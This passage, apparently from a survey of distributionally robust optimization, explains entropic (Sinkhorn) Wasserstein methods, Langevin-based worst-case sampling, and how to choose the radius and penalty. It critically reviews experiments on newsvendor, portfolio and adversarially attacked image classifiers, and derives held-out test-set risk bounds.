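On average, the differences between levels add up to the gradient based on 2^L draws. With L = 7, the estimate has the same bias as one based on 128 draws but uses only about 4 draws per step on average. The total number of draws falls to order δ^(−2), up to logarithmic factors. For δ = 0.01, ignoring those factors and constants, this is 10,000 draws instead of a million. The rate nearly matches the best possible one for ordinary convex training and does not depend on the number of training points.

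They use these gradients in stochastic mirror descent, which generalizes gradient descent by measuring step length in a way that suits the parameter set. With squared Euclidean distance it is ordinary projected gradient descent, while Kullback-Leibler divergence suits portfolio weights that sum to one. The analysis assumes that the loss is bounded and is convex and Lipschitz in the parameters.

The learner still has to find λ. Wang and colleagues search an interval for it rather than update it together with the model, because the gradient with respect to λ becomes unstable when λ is small. Each round evaluates two values inside the interval and discards a third of it. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with 1/δ, but its bound includes a term proportional to B/(λ_min τ), where B is the largest loss and λ_min is now the lower end of the search interval. With B = 1, λ_min = 0.5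 and τ = 0.01, that term alone adds about 490 rounds to the bound.

### Less penalty, harder sampling

The near-δ^(−2) rate applies to solving the smoothed problem at a fixed β. To approach the original worst case, we must also reduce β, and then the constants in the rate matter.

For the quadratic peak in the ten-dimensional cube, more than half the mass of the entropic worst case lies within √(5β) of the peak. At β = 0.1, about one in 13,000 draws from the uniform reference lands there. At β = 0.01 it is one in 1.3 billion, and at β = 0.001 one in 130 trillion. Each tenfold cut in β reduces the bias by a factor of five to seven but makes useful draws 100,000 times rarer.

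A reference distribution centered on the training point helps if the worst destination is within the width of the noise. But with d inputs and σ below ρ/√d, a move of length ρ in a single direction is more than √d standard deviations, which means more than ten for 100 inputs.

### Sampling from the worst case directly

Two papers from late 2025 avoid waiting for lucky draws by moving the perturbed points towards the worst case. Both fix the penalty on transport instead of the radius. The basic method is Langevin sampling, which repeats the step

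z′ ← z′ + h∇g(z′) + √(2hβ)·ξ,

where h is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. For small steps, the distribution of z′ approaches a density proportional to e^(g/β), which is the entropic worst case when the reference is ordinary volume. The learner then updates the model with the loss gradient at the sampled point, so there is no logarithm to estimate. Without the noise, this is the gradient ascent of Sinha and colleagues.

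On the quadratic peak, Langevin sampling works well even at small β, because every step pulls the point towards the peak. Sampling is harder when there are several peaks. In the earlier two-peak example, g was 0.75 at the nearer peak and 2 at the farther one. To get from the nearer peak to the farther one, a point has to pass through a region where g is about −1, which is 1.75 below the nearer peak. The waiting time is roughly proportional to e^(1.75/β), which is about 33 at β = 0.5 and about 40 million at β = 0.1.

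Wang handles this difficulty by assuming a log-Sobolev inequality, whose constant α determines how quickly the sampler converges. The loss must also have Lipschitz gradients. If the loss varies by at most B, the paper guarantees an α proportional to e^(−4B/β), and its bound on the number of Langevin steps grows like 1/α³. For losses with bounded slope, Wang gives another constant whose exponent does not depend on β. This constant cannot hold for small β, because the two-peak loss with rounded peaks has a bounded slope and still traps the sampler.

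For nonconvex training, Wang proves that about δ^(−6) gradient evaluations bring the root mean square gradient of the objective below δ, with δ^(−4) model updates and about δ^(−2) Langevin steps per update. A second algorithm keeps a set of perturbed points for each training point and moves them one step per model update. Wang's introduction gives a rate of δ^(−4) for this algorithm, but the convergence theorem gives δ^(−6), and the analysis assumes infinitely many perturbed points per training point.

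*Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* treats the Langevin step as one of several interchangeable samplers:

- Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao sampling adds a birth-death step that copies some points and removes others. It can quickly shift mass to a better peak, but only after at least one point has found that peak.
- Stein variational sampling moves a group of points without random noise, using a kernel to keep them apart.
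- Rejection sampling requires a smooth loss and a sufficiently strong transport penalty.

The paper also suggests using samples from an earlier stage of the flow if the final ones look unrealistic, instead of rerunning the sampler with a different penalty. The earlier samples are milder perturbations, not the worst case for the chosen penalty. Wang objects that the paper's convergence analysis uses a constant step size, which leaves an error that does not vanish.

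These guarantees are strongest when λ is large enough to make g strongly concave, but in that case gradient ascent without entropy already finds the worst perturbation. Entropy helps most when the valleys between the peaks of g are at most a few times β deep, because the noise can then move points across them. Reducing β to remove the bias makes the same valleys harder to cross.

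## Measured performance and the choice of radius and penalty

A method can lower the average loss on new data from the training distribution, limit the loss when the distribution shifts, or produce an objective that reliably bounds the true risk from above. A method that does one of these may not do the others. Most published comparisons test the first or second, and many solve or tune the baseline less carefully than the proposed method.

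### Newsvendors and portfolios

Wang and colleagues test Sinkhorn training on a newsvendor who pays 5 for each unit and sells it for 7. Each training sample contains 10, 30 or 100 demands drawn from an exponential distribution, a gamma distribution or a mixture of two truncated normals. They choose hyperparameters by five-fold cross-validation and run each experiment in 200 independent trials. They score each method by the share of ordinary training's excess loss that it removes, where excess loss is the loss above the best achievable.

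In the box plots, one of the two Sinkhorn versions (p = 1 or p = 2) always scores best. The W₂ method improves on ordinary training by less, and a method based on a Kullback-Leibler ball sometimes does worse than ordinary training. The plots give no numbers, and their caption gives a sample size of 20, which doesn't match any of the three in the text. The plots omit W₁ because it gives the same order as ordinary training. When demand is below the order, each further unit drop in demand costs 7, regardless of the order. If demand can move freely, the W₁ penalty is therefore 7ρ for every order and cannot affect the choice.

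The test demands come from the training distribution, so this experiment measures only protection against sampling error. The best order is the level that demand falls below with probability 2/7. Ordinary training estimates this level with one of the ten observed demands, and the estimate varies a lot from sample to sample. The Sinkhorn method blurs the data, which could make the estimate vary less even without an adversary. The comparison does not include ordinary training on blurred data, which would show how much of the gain comes from robustness.

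The portfolio test is fairer to the Wasserstein baselines, because both have exact convex formulations. The objective is the expected loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. Wang and colleagues try 30 assets with 30 to 400 samples, and 100 samples with 5 to 100 assets. The Sinkhorn versions again score higher in the box plots, and the Kullback-Leibler method falls behind as the number of assets grows. When they increase the entropy penalty, retuning the radius each time, performance generally improves and then gets worse.

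The Sinkhorn method is faster in one of these examples and slower in the other. For 100 exponential demands, it takes 0.1 seconds, while the W₂ method takes 1.3 seconds because it has to search a grid of demand values. For a portfolio problem with 100 assets and 100 samples, the Sinkhorn method takes 0.48 seconds and the exact W₂ method takes 0.06 seconds.

### Attacks on linear image classifiers

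For their third test, Wang and colleagues train linear classifiers on 512 features that a pretrained network extracts from each image. They use four datasets and either attack the test features or add random noise to them. On all four datasets, the Sinkhorn classifiers' error rates rise more slowly as the perturbation grows.

All the robust methods here use a fixed transport penalty λ. Wang and colleagues try 12 values of λ for the Wasserstein baselines and nine combinations of λ and entropy strength for the Sinkhorn methods, and report the best performance from each grid. They solve the Wasserstein problems with a gradient heuristic, which they say did not produce satisfactory classifiers.

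For W₁, an exact solution is available. The logistic loss is convex in the features, so at a fixed λ the adversary either gains nothing by moving a point or gains without limit. Their W₁ distance adds up the changes in all the features. If w_c is the weight vector of class c, the loss of a point with label y is

log Σ_c exp(⟨w_c − w_y, x⟩),

and its steepest slope is the largest coordinate of any difference w_c − w_y, in absolute value. The W₁ problem is therefore ordinary training with the constraint that no coordinate differs by more than λ between two classes. This is a convex problem for any number of classes, although Wang and colleagues call it intractable for more than two.

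The W₂ penalty is λ times half the squared distance. Gradient ascent reliably finds the worst perturbation if λ exceeds half the squared spectral norm of the weight matrix. For the largest λ in the grid, 100, this condition holds for norms up to about 14. At lower values of λ, the search may fail. The experiment therefore shows that Sinkhorn training did better than this gradient-ascent heuristic, but not that the Sinkhorn objective is better than the Wasserstein one.

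### Attacks on deep networks

*Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* trains all layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified under attacks with a Euclidean size limit, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | No attack | Attack size 0.005 | Attack size 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.35 | 25.79 | 78.32 |
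| Transport penalty only | 6.27 | 22.27 | 71.24 |
| Entropy, dual gradients | 14.12 | 19.21 | 32.00 |
| Entropy, Langevin sampling | 12.09 | 16.47 | 27.70 |
| Entropy, Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao sampling | 11.10 | 15.39 | 26.73 |

The entropic methods roughly double the error on clean images but more than halve it under the strongest attack. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with a smaller network, the two sampling methods match ordinary training's 0.92% error on clean images. Under the strongest Euclidean attack, the error is 27.4% for ordinary training, 29.2% with only a transport penalty, and 20.8% with Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao sampling.

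In the CIFAR-10 comparison, every robust method uses the same transport penalty, equivalent to λ = 5 with squared distance, but the perturbations differ in size. Without entropy regularization, the adversary moves an image by a tenth of the loss gradient. With it, the adversary also adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 to every input value, even where the loss is flat. The noise has a typical length of nearly 9 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at its original size.

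Training on noisy copies regularizes a model even without an adversary, as we saw from the ridge penalty in the linear regression example. The table has no baseline with the same noise and no adversary, so we can't use it to measure the adversary's contribution. The two sampling methods also average the gradient over eight perturbed copies of each image.

Wang tunes the Sinkhorn and Wasserstein methods to try to equalize their perturbations, keeping them within 4% of the average image norm. On MNIST, the Sinkhorn method has a lower error than the Wasserstein method at every attack size. The paper's entropy parameter is the variance of the noise on each pixel. A variance of 0.1 works best against weak attacks and 1 against strong ones. On CIFAR-10, a variance of 0.01 already improves on the Wasserstein method, but a variance of 1 reduces accuracy on clean images to 10%, no better than guessing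 among ten classes.

The 4% limit is hard to reconcile with these settings. Noise of variance 0.1 on each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image typically has a norm of about 8.9, and the average image has a norm of about 9 when pixel values range from 0 to 1. The full entropic worst case therefore cannot satisfy the limit, and the two methods may still have trained on perturbations of very different sizes.

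### Learning the reference distribution

Sun and Liu (2026), in *Robust Generalization with Adaptive Optimal Transport Priors for Decision-Focused Learning*, build the reference distribution from related data. They train an image encoder on classes with many examples, then use it to classify images from new classes with one, five or ten labelled images each. For each new class, a transport plan measures its similarity to the old classes, and the reference is a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the old classes and weighted by that similarity.

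In a transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with medium Gaussian noise on the test features, the method's accuracy is 22.7% with one labelled image per class, compared with 17.5% for the Wasserstein baseline. With ten labelled images per class, the accuracies are 60.3% for the method and 58.9% for the baseline. In a transfer from miniImageNet to CIFAR-100 with Laplace noise and ten images per class, the method reaches 28.1% and the baseline 23.0%.

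These gains may not come from robustness. The new method uses the means and covariances of the old classes, while the Wasserstein baseline uses only the shared encoder and the new images. Sun and Liu list fixed settings for their method, including a radius parameter of 5, but report no tuning for the Wasserstein baseline. The image tests also lack a Sinkhorn baseline with a fixed reference, which would isolate the effect of adapting the reference.

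The training objective is also not a worst-case loss, because the adversary raises the score of every class, including the correct one, and raising the correct class's score lowers the loss. The value of the objective is therefore not an upper bound on the loss under shift.

The paper's synthetic test is difficult to interpret. In one setting, the paper reports an average accuracy of 78.1% and an accuracy of 98.9% on the worst 10%, but it defines the second figure as the accuracy on the lowest-performing classes, which cannot be higher than the average.

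### How often the objective covers the true risk

Azizian and colleagues test the upper bound on synthetic data. They draw training sets, minimize the robust objective on each, and count how often the minimized value is at least the trained model's true risk. They use 200 training sets of 1,000 points each for linear regression with ten parameters, and 100 sets of 500 points each for logistic regression with five. They set the width σ and the entropy penalty ε proportional to the radius.

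In both linear and logistic regression, the proportion of samples on which the robust risk is at least the true risk approaches 1 as the radius grows, and the curves with and without entropy are almost identical. The loss f(z) = z illustrates why the proportion rises, because its robust risk is the sample mean plus ρ. For samples of 1,000 points from data with standard deviation 1, the proportion is about 62% at ρ = 0.01, 94% at 0.05 and 99.9% at 0.1.

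The experiment goes beyond the theory by comparing the entropic objective with the true risk. Without a shift, the theorem of Azizian and colleagues for that objective covers only the smoothed risk, the average loss on new data with the reference noise added. However, the experiment checks only the trained model, while the theorem covers every model in the class. Even if the bound held on all 200 training sets, a failure rate of up to about 1.5% would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

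Each point on these curves uses a radius fixed in advance, so the experiment does not show how often the bound holds after cross-validation. The other comparisons report only performance on test data, not whether the training objective was at least as large as the test loss.

### Cross-validation

Five-fold cross-validation splits the sample into five parts, trains on four and measures the loss on the fifth, repeating until each part has been held out once. The learner then picks the radius with the lowest average loss. Each model trains on only 80% of the data, so if the best radius shrinks like 1/√n, the chosen radius is about 12% too large for the full sample.

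This procedure selects for protection against sampling error but not against a later shift, because all five parts come from the same distribution. A user who expects a shift needs either validation data with a similar shift or outside knowledge, such as the size of measurement errors, to set the radius.

Tuning the penalty λ is often easier than tuning the radius ρ, because λ can stay fixed while the model trains. Wang recommends tuning either ρ or λ together with the entropy strength. Tuning ρ and tuning λ can lead to different models when the loss is not convex in the parameters.

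### A radius from the profile function

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy choose the radius without cross-validation. For each parameter value θ, their profile function gives the smallest distance from P_n to a distribution under which θ satisfies the first-order condition for minimizing the average loss. They set the radius to a high quantile of this distance at the true best parameters θ*. With probability equal to the quantile level, the ambiguity set then contains a distribution for which θ* is optimal.

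When we estimate a mean with squared loss, θ* is the true mean. The smallest change in W₂ that makes θ* optimal shifts every data point by the error in the sample mean, so the profile distance under W₂ is the size of that error. For data with standard deviation s, the 95% radius is about 1.96s/√n.

For the square-root lasso, suppose that all the true coefficients are zero and only the inputs can move. Let eᵢ be the error in output i, and measure distance by the largest coordinate change. The adversary must make the average of eᵢxᵢ zero, and the least W₂ distance that achieves this is

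‖(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ‖_∞ / √((1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ²).

The size of the errors cancels, so we do not need to know the noise variance. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, each coordinate of this ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The required radius grows only like √(log d) with the number of inputs d. With 1,000 data points, the 95% radius is about 0.062 for one input and 0.11 for 100. When the true coefficients are not zero, the limiting distribution is more complicated, and Blanchet and colleagues bound it by one that is easier to simulate.

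The 95% profile radius is chosen to cover the best parameters with about 95% probability, but the robust risk may bound the true risk less often. Suppose we estimate the mean of a variable that is 0 with probability 95% and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. For samples of 10,000 points, the radius is about 0.0044. The robust risk of the sample mean is at least as large as its true risk in only about 82% of samples, because the radius accounts for the error in the sample mean but not for the larger error in the sample standard deviation.

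### When there are as many parameters as data points

The theory behind a radius proportional to 1/√n assumes a fixed number of parameters. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler, 2022) studies linear models in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the sample size. It shows that, with independent Gaussian inputs, the squared estimation error converges to a value given by a min-max problem with at most four scalar variables. Solving this problem at different radii shows which radius gives the smallest error, without training a model at each one.

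Ridge regression shows why the best penalty need not shrink with more data in this setting. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the noise is Gaussian and the direction of the true coefficient vector is random. If the learner adds c‖θ‖² to the mean squared error, the best c is

(d/n) × noise variance / ‖θ*‖².

When there are half as many parameters as data points and the noise variance equals ‖θ*‖², the best c is ½ at every sample size. Using the formula in practice requires estimating the noise variance and ‖θ*‖. Cross-validation avoids these estimates but requires many training runs.

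### Setting the entropy penalty and its width

The entropic objective requires choosing two more parameters, a penalty strength and a reference width. For 784 inputs and a radius of 0.1, the earlier limit on the width, σ < ρ/√d, is about 0.0036 per input. The image experiments above add far more noise than this, so we should treat the noise as part of the method rather than a small numerical correction.

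To approximate the Wasserstein worst case, it makes sense to reduce the entropy strength until the objective value settles, with enough random draws to keep the sampling bias small. Tuning the strength by cross-validation for low test error can give a much larger value. The curves in Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the best strength can be well above the smallest one tested.

Vincent, Azizian and colleagues (2024) provide *skwdro*, a Python library for Wasserstein distributionally robust training. It includes estimators compatible with scikit-learn and a wrapper for PyTorch neural networks. The library minimizes an entropically smoothed robust objective, so it can handle models that have no exact penalty formula. Entropic smoothing and sampling both bias the computed value downward, so a user who wants an upper bound needs to check the trained model separately.

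### What tuning does to the guarantee

A guarantee that holds with 95% confidence at a fixed radius may hold with less confidence if the learner uses the same data to choose the radius. Suppose again that f(z) = z, and that the data are 10,000 points from a distribution with standard deviation 1. At radii of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, the robust risk is at least the true risk on about 69%, 84% and 98% of samples. If the learner uses the data to choose among these radii, this bound is guaranteed to hold on only about 69% of samples, because the learner might choose the smallest radius on exactly the samples where that radius is too small.

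As explained earlier, tuning does not reduce the Wasserstein objective's confidence below its level at the smallest radius in the grid. If σ and ε grow with the radius, the entropic objective may fall and lose this protection. For example, when the data lie at the peak of a concave loss, a wider blur lowers the objective. We can still require the bound to hold at every setting in the grid at once. With nine settings and an overall failure probability of 5%, each setting can fail with probability at most 0.56%. If the minimum radius is proportional to √((1 + log(1/δ))/n), this stricter limit makes the radius about 25% larger.

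If one half of the data is used to choose the radius and the other half to train the model, the radius does not depend on the training data, so the original theorem applies. Training on only half the data raises the minimum radius by a factor of √2 under the gradient condition.

A held-out test set gives a simpler bound that does not depend on the radius theorems. Suppose the loss lies in an interval of width B, and m test points played no part in training or tuning. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is at most

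test loss + B√(log(1/δ)/(2m)).

With B = 1, 10,000 test points and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.012. It does not depend on the number of parameters, because the model was fixed before we saw the test points.

The same idea covers shifts. Fix λ before looking at the test set, and for each test point zⱼ compute φ_λ(zⱼ), the largest value of the loss minus λ times the transport cost. These values lie in the same interval as the loss, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for every radius ρ,

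true robust risk ≤ λρ^p + (1/m) Σⱼ φ_λ(zⱼ) + B√(log(1/δ)/(2m)).

The sampling term is again 0.012 in the example. This bound covers only the trained model, whereas Sinha and colleagues' bound covers every model in the class. Like their test-set certificate, this bound requires the true maximum at each test point, not an entropic soft maximum.
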